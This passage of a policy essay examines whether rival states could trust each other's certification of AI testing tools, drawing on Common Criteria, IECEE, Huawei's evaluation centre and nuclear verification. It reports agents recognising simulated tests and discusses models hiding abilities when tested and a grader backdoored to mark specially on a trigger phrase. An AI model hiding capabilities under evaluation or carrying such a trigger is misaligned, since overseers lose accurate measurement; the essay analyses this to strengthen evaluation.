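A scorer that looks for an exact string, like the flag in a hacking exercise, is easy to certify. The laboratory can submit right and wrong answers and check that the scorer marks each one correctly, much as the FIPS 140 programme tests encryption. But many tests have no exact answer, and testers increasingly use AI models to mark them.

In the third joint exercise, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and people then judged the same records. The larger model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues found that the AI judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the people. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that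 the agent had begun the harmful task but labelled the result an "outright refusal".

The human judges are an imperfect standard because they disagreed among themselves about, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some disagreement between human and AI judges is therefore unavoidable, but confusing an attempt with a refusal is a mistake.

Errors in marking can also make other results hard to interpret. South Korean testers found that one large model did worse on the fraud tasks than a smaller version of the same model. They could not tell whether the larger model had really behaved worse or the AI judge had marked some answers wrongly.

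AI graders may also favour answers they wrote themselves. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as its own grader, so a careless tester could easily bias a result this way. A profile could forbid self-grading. It could also require a fixed copy of the grader on the test machine, since a company that offers a model over the internet can change it at any time.

Evaluators would learn little about such a grader from its source code, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. They could instead measure how often it agrees with people from both states on a sample of answers. The International Network recommends this kind of check for all AI graders. It would catch a poor grader, but would probably miss one that somebody had trained to mark normally except when an answer contained a particular phrase.

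Rival states might therefore prefer tests that a simple rule can mark. This could work quite well for hacking, because a model either gets into the system or doesn't. For advice on building a biological weapon, such tests would probably cover only scattered facts. The network also warns that deciding to automate marking can push testers towards whatever is easy to score by machine.

### Models that notice the test

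Some of the agents in the third exercise identified their surroundings as simulated. When a tester asked one to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, it did so and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In the English tests, the testers counted at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other, out of 156 tasks each. They attributed many, but not all, of these cases to unrealistic software.

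Seven cases are too few to have affected the overall scores much, but the testers could count only those in which the agent revealed that it had noticed the test. As the International Network points out, a model may recognise a test without writing about it, and researchers cannot yet measure that reliably.

Models that behave differently when tested would seriously limit what certification can offer, because the fault would not be in the tool. If a model hides its hacking ability whenever it detects signs of a test, its low score would be misleading even if the tool presented the tasks properly, recorded the failures accurately and protected the log from tampering. A laboratory could check the tasks for obvious clues, such as invented company names or files that no real computer would have. But a model may detect clues that an evaluator misses, and a later model may detect clues that an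 earlier one did not. The laboratory's finding could therefore become outdated without any change to the tool.

### Standards for testing AI and for the laboratories

In February 2026, the network published eight practices that its members agree on, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, match the test conditions to that purpose, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should check the quality of their results, state how uncertain those results are, and report each test separately. They should also consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

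The members had not agreed on five matters: whether a test needs an explicit account of how the ability being tested could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible reporting templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. At least two of these would matter to a certification body. It could not approve a tool for secret tasks without a rule on disclosure, and a certificate for testing a bare model might not apply when the same model has a web browser and a command line.

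The network's longer guidance, from July 2026, builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide from NIST. The guidance covers existing automated tests but not how to write new tests, interpret results or test agents, although many of its practices also apply to agents. An agreement about models that can hack unaided would depend heavily on the missing topics. The members plan to work on agents next.

Some of the recommendations would translate well into a profile. For example, a laboratory can check each item on the list of what a log should contain. It would be much harder to pass or fail a tool on a recommendation to "consider" whether a test measures the right ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter wording, requiring tests of models to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, but someone still has to decide what counts as demonstrating them.

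Other standards cover related subjects. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards body, is about protecting AI, but a well-protected model can still have dangerous abilities. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its work with AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that audit that management.

Laboratories that test AI models could already seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. They would have to validate their methods and estimate the uncertainty of their measurements, which would both be demanding for model tests. AI testing laboratories do not seem to have an equivalent of the supplement for Common Criteria laboratories, so an accreditation body would have to decide for itself what makes them competent.

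The network is most likely to write such a supplement, since its members have spent two years comparing their methods. In joint exercises, they traced a six-point difference to a few lines of someone else's code. China and Russia are not members and have not taken part in the exercises, so they lack this experience.

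## Whether a rival state could rely on a foreign certificate

Singapore, Britain and the United States resolved their conflicting maths scores by opening their code and logs to one another. Rival states might refuse to do that, so a certificate would appeal to them. The argument that they could rely on one has five premises:

1. The two states can agree on written requirements for an AI testing tool.
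2. Competent laboratories in either state would reach the same verdict on a tool.
3. The certifying state would not knowingly pass a corrupted tool, or the other side would probably catch it.
4. The accepting state can confirm that the tool in use is the one the laboratory examined.
5. The rules for disputes and withdrawal leave a bargain worth keeping.

If all five are true, a state could accept a rival's certificate without doing its own evaluation, as CCRA members do with one another's. Relying on the certificate would be unwise if even one is false. For example, an honest certificate gives little assurance if somebody swaps the tool afterwards.

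### Proposals to recognise AI approvals from abroad

Several authors have proposed that states recognise one another's approvals of AI. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025), which compares American, European and Asian rules, suggests agreements that would let a model approved under the EU's AI Act enter other markets. The states would first settle on shared criteria for assessing safety and risk.

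The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for national frameworks that require developers to show that their models are safe. A state might, for instance, require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before training continues. The frameworks could differ between countries, but *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, asks states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability".

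LawAI's *International governance of civilian AI* proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions and that states ban imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The plan borrows from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. *Position* (2026) is more modest and argues for technical protocols in the style of ISO standards, so that countries with different laws could describe an AI system's risks in the same machine-readable form.

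None of these proposals applies the Common Criteria model to the software that does the testing. The case for recognising AI testing tools therefore rests on an imperfect analogy with products such as firewalls and smart cards. Unlike a firewall, an AI testing tool that works may harm the government that certified it by exposing that government's own violation.

### Premise 1: agreeing on written requirements

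China and Russia already base national standards on the Common Criteria, so rivals can work from the same text. Rivals have also cooperated on more sensitive subjects. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of estimating its size. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment, which helped arms control agreements to progress.

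*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a rival state could rely on a foreign certificate. It assigns standards for product testing and measurement to like-minded states, because such standards reflect their values and appetite for risk. For a group that includes both the United States and China, it suggests standards for processes, such as plans for responding to incidents. An AI testing tool falls into the first category.

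Much of a protection profile for AI testing software has little to do with values. Two governments that disagree about free speech can both want a log that nobody can alter. They are more likely to argue over which tasks reveal a dangerous ability and what score should count as a violation. They would have to set that score anyway, because without it they would have no agreement to check.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that each government set its own targets and license private regulators, and that companies choose a regulator licensed by several governments. The United States and China would then not need to agree on technical standards. This could suit a company that sells facial recognition in both countries, but it would not help two states that need to interpret the same result in the same way. It also assumes that rival governments would license the same regulator, which is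 plausible for checking a testing tool's security but much less certain for checking its tasks.

### Premise 2: reaching the same verdict

CCRA members lowered the ceiling for mutual recognition to EAL2 partly because they doubted that laboratories in different countries would reach the same verdict on harder questions. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) reports that 45.9% of survey participants agreed that the countries where their products are sold lack mutual recognition of Common Criteria certificates. This may partly reflect differences in national rules rather than in laboratories' judgement. The United States, for instance, kept products on its list for two years, while other countries kept them for five.

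However, formal recognition of laboratories already crosses political divides. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, checks whether each country's accreditation body has signed one of two global recognition arrangements, IAF or ILAC. The ILAC arrangement covers laboratories, and both NVLAP in the United States and China's national accreditation body have signed it. Each therefore accepts the other as fit to judge a laboratory's general competence.

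Laboratories in Beijing and Washington would probably agree on whether a testing tool detects an altered log, because each can alter a log and check. They might disagree about whether a strange piece of code is a hidden function or clumsy programming. Friendly governments can leave such a disagreement to their experts, but rivals may suspect that the other side's laboratory is following orders. Rival states can therefore expect agreement on checks that either side can repeat, but not on much of a source code review.

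### Premise 3: an honest certifier, or one that gets caught

#### Kallberg's argument

In his 2012 article on the Common Criteria, subtitled "Trust, Alliances, and Potential Betrayal", the political scientist Jan Kallberg argued chiefly that trust "can change over time" (quoted in Mat Isa, Mahmod et al., 2016, *A Formal Calculus for International Relations Computation and Evaluation*). States become more selfish when national security is at stake. Kallberg concluded that the Common Criteria could not survive in the long run as a global system and should rely on "established groupings of trust", such as defence alliances and economic partnerships.

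Events since then offer some support. In March 2022, within three weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany's BSI warned against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. BSI was concerned that Russia might force the company to attack its customers, or use the company without its knowledge, rather than about a particular flaw in the software. An evaluation of the software a month earlier could not have ruled out either risk.

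The CCRA depends on trust between governmental organisations as well as on technical standards. The Franco-German agreement, ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, also requires "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations". Several of the organisations in the CCRA are intelligence agencies or belong to one, including those that run the American, Canadian, Australian and Spanish schemes. These agencies are good at finding hidden functions, but they also have reasons to plant them and some idea of which ones a laboratory would miss.

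Intelligence agencies have rigged security products on a large scale. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than 120 governments and rigged many of the machines so that its owners could read the messages. The targets included NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. The case shows that a government may be willing to deceive its allies as well as its rivals, and can keep doing so for decades. It is not evidence about laboratories, because Crypto AG's machines did not have Common Criteria certificates.

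*Trust in Transatlantic Relations* (2019) argues that NATO members have had to cultivate trust and manage mistrust since the alliance began. Kallberg's groupings would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it.

In *A unified trust model for common criteria recognition arrangement for product acceptance*, Mat Isa (2018) tried to extend Kallberg's groups with "bridging" nations that belong to more than one group. If state A trusts B, and B trusts C, B could carry trust from one group to the other. A simulation based on international relations from 1999 to 2014 ranked the United States, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, France and Germany as the most trustworthy certifiers.

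A bridging state could be useful to two rivals, but the model has two weaknesses. It ranks states by their foreign relations, which may have little to do with the quality of their laboratories. Spain ranks near the top, although Ross Anderson accused it of letting its laboratories be lenient with customers. Trust also does not always pass along a chain, as Mat Isa and colleagues accept in their earlier paper. The United States might trust Singapore completely and still reject a Chinese tool that Singapore had accepted.

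#### Reputation and shared interests

The opposing argument is that rivals can cooperate without liking each other because they deal with each other repeatedly. A state that certifies a corrupted tool gains once, but if caught, it loses recognition for all its later tools and possibly the whole agreement. McGillivray and Smith (2000), as summarized by Mat Isa and colleagues, argued that punishing those who break off cooperation can make partners more honest.

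The threat works only if cheating is likely to come to light. Let *G* be the gain from a corrupted tool, *L* the loss if the other side discovers it, and *p* the chance of discovery. Cheating is a bad bet when

*p · L > G*.

If *p* is 5%, the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain. *p* could well be that low, since CCRA reviews sample only a few files and could miss a well-hidden flaw even in the right file. Outside researchers exposed the flaws in Taiwan's cards and Infineon's chips, but they were able to download the public keys or buy the products. A testing tool that runs in a guarded room with secret tasks would give outsiders much less to examine. Publishing the tool's code would raise *p*, which is a good argument for certifying open-source tools.

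Rival states may also both want testing tools that work. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* compares an AI that has escaped human control to an alien invasion, which might lead governments to put aside their feuds. A government that fears its own models as well as its rival's has reason to want accurate tests of both. If it made a tool that overlooked hacking ability in every model, it could miss a dangerous model of its own.

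A shared fear of AI gives a rival state limited protection against a corrupted testing tool, because it makes a government want good information for itself but not necessarily for its rival. The certifying government could give its rival the corrupted tool and keep a clean copy, or design the tool to understate the danger of its own models only. It would then know how dangerous its models were, while its rival would not.

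#### How much a certificate changes the odds

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival state submits 1,000 tools for certification and has corrupted 100 of them. If every uncorrupted tool passes and the evaluation catches half of the corrupted ones, then 50 of the 950 certified tools, or about 5.3%, are corrupted.

More generally, let *c* be the share of tools that are corrupted before the evaluation, and *d* the share of those that the evaluation catches. All the honest tools pass, which is *1 − c* of the total. So do the corrupted tools that escape, which are *c(1 − d)*. The corrupted share of certified tools is therefore

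*c(1 − d) / [(1 − c) + c(1 − d)] = c(1 − d) / (1 − cd)*.

If the certification body is complicit and lets every corrupted tool through, *d* is zero and the formula reduces to *c*, so the certificate has no value as evidence. If the accepting state runs its own test and catches 90% of the corrupted tools, *d* rises to 0.9.

| Where the tools come from | Corrupted beforehand | Who checks them | Corrupted tools caught | Corrupted share of accepted tools |
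|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 10% | Honest certifier | 50% | 5.3% |
| Rival | 10% | Complicit certifier | 0% | 10% |
| Rival | 10% | Complicit certifier, then the accepting state | 90% | 1.1% |
| Rival | 10% | Honest certifier, then the accepting state | 95% | 0.6% |
| Ally | 0.1% | Honest certifier | 50% | 0.05% |

The fourth row depends on the two checks missing different things. If both used the same list of attacks, the second might catch little that the first missed.

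The result depends most on the share of tools that are corrupted at the start. The risk from a rival's tools roughly doubles if its certifier is complicit rather than honest, but falls by a factor of about 100 if the rival is replaced with an ally. With a complicit certifier, the accepting state's own test would have to catch about 99.5% of the rival's corrupted tools to bring the risk down to the ally's level. This supports Kallberg only if the assumed shares of corrupted tools, 10% for the rival and 0.1% for the ally, are roughly right, and nobody has measured either. An assumption of 0.1% would have badly misled some of Crypto AG's customers.

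The catch rate is also uncertain, because a laboratory's record with ordinary products shows only how well it finds honest mistakes. If the government that corrupts a tool also controls the certification body, the catch rate for such tools could be near zero, even if the laboratory has an excellent record with firewalls.

How small a risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose relying on a sound tool brings a benefit *B* and relying on a corrupted one does harm *H*. If *t* is the chance that the tool is sound, relying on it is worthwhile when

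*t · B > (1 − t) · H*, or *t > H / (B + H)*.

Mat Isa and colleagues draw on Kydd (2005), who held that cooperation can begin only when each side's trust passes a minimum. In a simple version of this idea, the minimum depends on how the harm from accepting a bad tool compares with the benefit of accepting a sound one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the accepting state needs more than 90% confidence that the tool is sound. An honest rival certifier would raise its confidence to nearly 95%, but a complicit one would leave it at 90%, which is just too low. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the state needs more than 99% confidence. Even if it tested a complicit certifier's tools itself, with a test that catches 90% of bad ones, its confidence would reach only 98.9%.

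An undetected violation could be very harmful, so the higher threshold seems more accurate for an AI agreement. The third premise is therefore the weakest of the five. Concern for its reputation gives a rival some reason to certify honestly, but the accepting state would still need its own way to detect a corrupted tool, and mutual recognition was meant to spare it that work.

### Premise 4: confirming that the tool is the certified one

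The accepting state can calculate the installed tool's hash, or fingerprint, and compare it with the one in the certification report. The two will differ if anybody has changed the program.

This check is easy to defeat on a machine that belongs to the other state, because the host could display the right fingerprint while running a different program. Kallberg also worried that nobody controls how a company makes its products after certification. Companies do take precautions. Owl, which makes one-way network gateways, seals its boxes with tamper-evident tape and uses trusted carriers to track them, according to a document in the sec-certs database. These precautions guard against someone intercepting the box, but not against tampering by the sender.

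A better method is for the accepting state to build the tool itself. If the developer publishes the source code and ensures that the build always gives an identical result, both states can compile the code separately and compare fingerprints of the results. They then load the program onto a machine that both have inspected. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, could still add something. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code. The states would have to check the compiler too, and the machine's chips would remain a worry.

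Updating a testing tool would restart the certification process, but two states could keep the tool at one version more easily than telecom operators can avoid updating a live network.

The premise can hold for an open-source tool on a jointly controlled machine, but the same conditions partly weaken the case for recognition. A state that has the source code and the experts to build the tool can also review it, so it has less need of its rival's certificate.

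### Premise 5: a bargain that survives disputes

CCRA members can refuse a certificate on legal grounds, stop recognising it after a dispute, or ignore the arrangement because it is not binding. These loose rules do little harm when a ministry that rejects one firewall can buy another. In an AI agreement, a state could use them to reject any tool that gave an embarrassing result. But stricter rules might force a state to keep using a tool it had good reason to distrust.

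Any rule for withdrawing certificates also has to deal with flaws whose cause nobody can establish. After the ROCA flaw became public, neither Germany's BSI nor its French counterpart revoked the affected certificates. BSI held that it could withdraw a certificate only if it had issued it under a misconception, for example because of wrong evidence. It did not count a new attack as grounds for withdrawal, since certificates lose value over time anyway. This rule is sensible for honest mistakes, but under an AI agreement it would require the accepting state to prove that the evidence was false.

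Proof that a flaw was planted deliberately would be hard to find. A scorer that cuts off long answers could be a programmer's mistake or a spy's sabotage made to look like one, and the code would be the same in both cases. More than a decade after the leaks about Dual_EC_DRBG, nobody has published proof that the NSA held the key to it.

If the accepting state cannot tell whether a flaw is deliberate, it would have to rely on its prior opinion of the other state. Suppose honest mistakes leave a serious flaw in 20% of all tools, and a rival deliberately plants one in another 10% of its own. If both kinds are equally likely to be found, 10 of every 30 flaws found in the rival's tools are deliberate, or one in three. For an ally that plants flaws in 0.1% of its tools, the figure is about one in 200. The accepting state could therefore reasonably suspect an attack when it finds a bug in the rival's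 tool and assume the same bug was an accident in the ally's.

An accusation against the rival would still be wrong two times out of three. The agreement would probably not last if it treated every serious flaw as a betrayal. If each of five tools has a 20% chance of an innocent but serious flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is *1 − 0.8⁵*, or 67%. States would also have a reason to hide flaws they found in their own tools, because reporting one could end the agreement.

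A no-fault rule would avoid this. Either side could suspend a tool by showing that it had a serious flaw, without assigning blame, and both would repeat the affected tests with a replacement. Honest states could then report their mistakes safely. But a state caught cheating would lose only one tool, so there would be little to deter certifiers from cheating. Deterrence needs a large penalty when discovery is unlikely, but the agreement can't impose one when most of the flaws discovered are accidental.

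Several flaws found over repeated dealings give better evidence than a single flaw of whether a state planted them deliberately. An honest mistake should help either side about equally often. If five unrelated flaws in a state's tools were all honest mistakes, the chance that all five would favour that state would be about one in 32. The agreement could let single flaws pass and reserve the heavy penalty for such a pattern. But five flaws might take years to appear, and a state that wanted to hide one dangerous model might need only one flaw.

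## Arrangements between full recognition and separate testing

A state that distrusts a rival's certificate can still use some of the work behind it. In the five arrangements below, the accepting state either sees more than a certificate or does some of the checking itself. The last column refers to the two fears that a foreign AI testing tool gives wrong results and that it does something hidden, such as copying a model's weights.

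| Arrangement | Who tests | Who signs | What the other side sees | How disputes end | Fear it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign test report, domestic certificate | A laboratory in the certifying state | Each state, for its own territory | The full test report and, on request, a sample | A board of appeal | Wrong results, in part |
| Joint authority | A laboratory that both states accept | Both states | The laboratory's report | No certificate until both agree | Both, as far as the report goes |
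| Watched evaluation | The certifying state's laboratory | The certifying state | The tests as they happen | The accepting state can reject the tool | Wrong results from careless or faked tests |
| Examination by the accepting state | The accepting state's experts | The accepting state | Source code and the means to build the product | The accepting state decides | Both, if the code matches the product |
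| Separate checks of shared equipment | Both states, each for its own purpose | Each state, for its own check | The whole design | Nobody uses the equipment until both are satisfied | Each state checks for the one it has |

### Foreign test reports and domestic certificates

The United States, China and Russia already belong to a scheme for accepting each other's test results for electrical goods. The IECEE, a certification system of the International Electrotechnical Commission, runs this "CB scheme", named after the certification bodies that take part.

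Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell a kettle in Norway. Under the rules of procedure in IECEE (2006), it can apply to a Chinese certification body, which arranges for an approved laboratory to test samples against the international standard. If the kettle passes, the certification body signs a test certificate, which is valid only with the laboratory's report attached. The report gives results for each clause of the standard and includes photographs of the product. If Norway has declared differences between its own standard and the international one, the company can ask the laboratory to test for those too. A Norwegian certification body then examines the papers and perhaps a sample kettle. If it is satisfied, it issues a Norwegian certificate "without additional testing", preferably within 15 working days.

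The Norwegian body keeps the right to test the kettle again, though it should do so as little as possible. It may also challenge a certificate that is more than three years old. If it thinks the Chinese body made a mistake, it has to tell that body, and a board of appeal can hear the case if the two still disagree. (Some of these details may have changed, since IECEE's *Rules operational documents guides* lists a 24th edition of the rules, dated January 2025.)

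China joined in 1990 and has a vote, according to IECEE's *CNCA*, the entry for its certification authority. The United States joined in 1992, according to NEMA's *IECEE CB Scheme*. IECEE's *National certification bodies* still listed a Russian body in April 2025, more than three years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Members issued 134,403 certificates in 2025, according to *The CB scheme statistics for 2025 now available*, by the Norwegian testing company Nemko. Recognition works in both directions. In *IECEE-CB Certification*, the Chinese certification body CQC offers to convert foreign test certificates into its own and states that all 54 member countries recognise the certificates it issues.

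The IECEE does not seem to publish how often members demand new tests. Members do not always follow the scheme's rules. At the 2022 annual meeting, delegates asked Indonesia whether it still required an agreement between governments before it would accept a test certificate, a condition the rules do not allow. Indonesia gave no clear answer, according to Nemko's *Highlights of the annual CB scheme management meeting* (2022). A task force was already working to improve acceptance in all member countries, so the problem was probably not limited to Indonesia.

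Kettles are an easy case because any competent laboratory can test what happens when one boils dry, and they raise no concerns about espionage. Security is harder, even within this scheme. At the same meeting, Norway proposed using a European cybersecurity standard for household devices that connect to the internet. The United States and Canada opposed the idea, and the proposal went to another task force. The scheme does have a cybersecurity programme for industrial equipment.

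For an AI testing tool, the main gain over the CCRA would be that the accepting state gets every test result and can repeat some of the tests. A Common Criteria laboratory's technical report stays confidential. Suppose a laboratory made up ten of the 200 results in its report. If the accepting state repeats 40 tests chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of including at least one with a false result. Rivals would therefore want re-testing to be routine rather than kept to a minimum.

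Repeating a laboratory's tests shows whether it reported the results honestly, but probably won't reveal a hidden function in the tool that stayed inactive the first time. This arrangement suits checks that either side can easily repeat, such as whether the scorer gives equal answers equal marks.

### A joint authority

Two states could instead set up a joint body that issues a certificate only after both have signed it, as the United States and Canada normally do for encryption products. The accepting state's own officials would then read the laboratory's report and ask questions before anyone approved the tool.

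Brazil and Argentina, former rivals that had both run nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set a precedent in 1991 when they created a joint agency to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, and each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs the agency, which still exists. But relations had been improving for years before the agency was founded, and neither country had nuclear weapons to hide, so the case is weaker evidence of what the United States and China could manage.

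The weak point is the veto, because a state that expects a good tool to expose problems in one of its models can keep finding faults in the tool and never approve it. The two states could agree in advance to keep using the last approved version until both approve a new one, so that withholding approval wouldn't stop the testing. That would help less if the old version had become too easy for new models, because the state that gained from weak tests would then gain from delay.

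A joint authority also has to either let officials from both sides see the tool's secret tasks or exclude those tasks from its work, as the American and Canadian programme does with military products.

### Watching the evaluation

In a third arrangement, the certifying state's laboratory evaluates the tool while experts from the accepting state observe in person. The experts would observe the laboratory directly for every tool, whereas visitors in a shadow certification under the CCRA review how a certification body supervises its laboratories.

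The CB scheme uses a similar method for manufacturers' own testing laboratories, of which there are almost 2,000. According to IECEE, staff from the certification body or an approved laboratory, or a qualified local representative, watch every test at first. As their confidence grows, they watch selected parts of each test programme, and later parts of only some programmes.

Rival governments would have to be careful about reducing visits over time. A manufacturer that cuts corners will probably do so from the beginning, when someone is watching, but a government that plans to certify one rigged tool can follow the rules for years and wait until the visitors come less often. It would be safer to keep visiting just as often and let the visitors choose on the day which tests to attend.

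The cost would be manageable, since an agreement might need only a few certified tools. Evaluators spent six weeks testing Huawei's MindSpore 1.9, and two or three visitors could stay for the whole of an evaluation of that length.

Visitors can see whether a test took place and whether the written result matches what happened. They can also ask why the evaluators skipped part of the code. But a laboratory can deliberately miss a flaw by examining other parts of the code, and visitors who don't know where the flaw is may find nothing odd about that. To catch it, they would need to read the code themselves. The visits also carry a risk for the certifying state, because visitors would learn how its evaluators attack software, and its intelligence agency may use the same methods.

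### Britain's examination of Huawei's products

Britain went further with Huawei and examined the company's products itself, with the company's help. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it and employed its staff, but every permanent employee needed the same level of British security clearance as intelligence officers. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, had the final say on which products to examine.

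An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

#### What the centre found

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes the centre's work in 2018, when it had 38 staff and finished 39 product evaluations. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British telecom operators. Some were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors in parts of the software that anyone on the network could reach. A few serious ones remained from earlier versions, where the centre had already reported them.

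The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board wanted a detailed plan before it would believe that the engineering would improve. The NCSC believed that the defects, which any attacker could exploit, came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

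#### What it could not confirm

The centre read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran programs that Huawei had built in China. To confirm that the programs matched the code it had read, the centre tried to build them itself and compare the results with Huawei's, a check known as binary equivalence. By the end of 2018 it had succeeded with only one product, and no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that they did not have.

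The problem was how Huawei built its software. Some of the build tools could produce different output from the same code. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. The board wrote that until the company changed its methods, nobody could be confident that the code in Banbury matched the code in the networks.

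This also limits what readers can conclude from the NCSC's view of Chinese interference, which covers only the defects that the centre had found. If the running program might differ from the code the experts had read, they had little basis for ruling out a function that existed only in the program.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports better results for 2020. Huawei had supplied eight builds that the centre could link to their source code, and had promised the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. It had also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

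That seems to be the last published report. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, decided in 2021 not to publish any more, and that it is unclear whether the board still writes them.

#### Lessons for a testing tool

Britain learned far more this way than it would have from a certificate, and it did not have to trust a foreign laboratory. The board agreed its reports unanimously, so the Huawei executive on it accepted findings that were very damaging to the company. But Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling in Britain, and a rival government supplying a testing tool would not have that incentive.

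The centre also depended on Huawei in small ways. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of the nine requested pieces of hardware late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice. The board accepted the late deliveries because they hadn't held up the work, but a less cooperative supplier could slow an inconvenient examination in the same ways. American sanctions caused further difficulty, and in November 2020 the centre had to move into a new company, also owned indirectly by Huawei, to keep operating.

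An AI testing tool would be much easier to examine than a telecom network because it is smaller. Two states could also make an exactly repeatable build a condition of accepting any tool, whereas Britain asked for one only after the equipment was in place. The accepting state settles any disputes, as Britain did when it ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks. Under an AI agreement, that would again leave each state free to reject a tool whose results it disliked.

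### Separate checks of shared equipment

Nuclear inspections use a different arrangement, in which neither side relies on the other's verdict. The host certifies that the equipment is safe and will not reveal secrets, and the monitor authenticates the readings.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began working out how inspectors could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning how the weapon was designed. The project ended in 2002, and no agreement put its methods into use. But Russian scientists at the Sarov weapons laboratory built a measuring system of this kind with advice from American laboratories, and demonstrated it to American experts in 2009.

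The system's detectors recorded neutrons and gamma rays from the container in enough detail to reveal secrets. A computer compared the readings with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and showed only the results as red or green lights. The barrier around the computer protected the host's secrets. The system also had an open mode so that the monitor could check it. In this mode, both sides could see the full readings from a non-secret reference sample and check whether the lights were right. The system then switched to a closed mode to measure the secret object.

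This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show that the two governments would have trusted the lights in a real dispute. Simpler versions of the idea have worked under a treaty. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let the inspected side examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and impound anything that could do more than the inspection required.

#### The same method for AI models

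Two states could test an AI testing tool in the same way. In open mode, they would run it on a public model such as Llama 3.1, with every answer and mark visible, and compare the scores with their own. In closed mode, they would run the same copy on the host's secret model and release only whether the score passed an agreed limit. The host would check beforehand that no other information could get out.

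Each side also needs to know that nobody has altered the machine in use. They could prepare ten identical machines and let the monitor choose one at random for the test and five others to take apart. If the host has altered one machine, there is a 10% chance that it is the one in use. Altering two doesn't help the host, because the chance that one is in use and the other escapes examination is just under 9%. With three, the chance that one is in use and the other two escape falls to 5%. The method depends on the monitor recognising any alteration it sees, and it does not protect against a design flaw shared by all ten machines.

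Unlike plutonium, which gives off the same radiation whether or not anybody is measuring it, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Testers look for this by reading the model's answers, which the host wants to keep behind the barrier. The states might let the host's experts read the transcripts while the monitor's experts watch, or release a few harmless ones. Neither would be as good as letting the monitor's experts read all of them.

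Even so, this arrangement fits the problem best. It doesn't depend on the foreign certifier being honest, which was the least plausible assumption in the case for recognition. Each state looks for the danger it fears and has strong reason to search thoroughly. But both states need their own skilled evaluators, so the arrangement saves much less work than recognition would.

### Certifying jurisdictions instead of products

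*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions, so that states would not have to check each product. Auditors would examine a country's rules and regulators, much as a United Nations agency audits how well countries oversee air safety and leaves individual aircraft to them. Countries that failed the audit would face import bans.

One audit of a country's laws and regulator could cover hundreds of AI companies, which is an advantage for ordinary commercial AI. It would help less with testing tools. An audit can show that a country is able to check its tools properly, but the government could still order a competent regulator to pass one bad tool. Reviews of certification bodies under the CCRA have the same weakness.

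The threat of an import ban might also fail against the states that matter most, the United States and China. Banning their goods would hurt the country imposing the ban, so many governments would look for an excuse to avoid it.

No government appears to have taken up the proposal, but researchers still cite it. Examples include *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance.

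### Openings in current diplomacy

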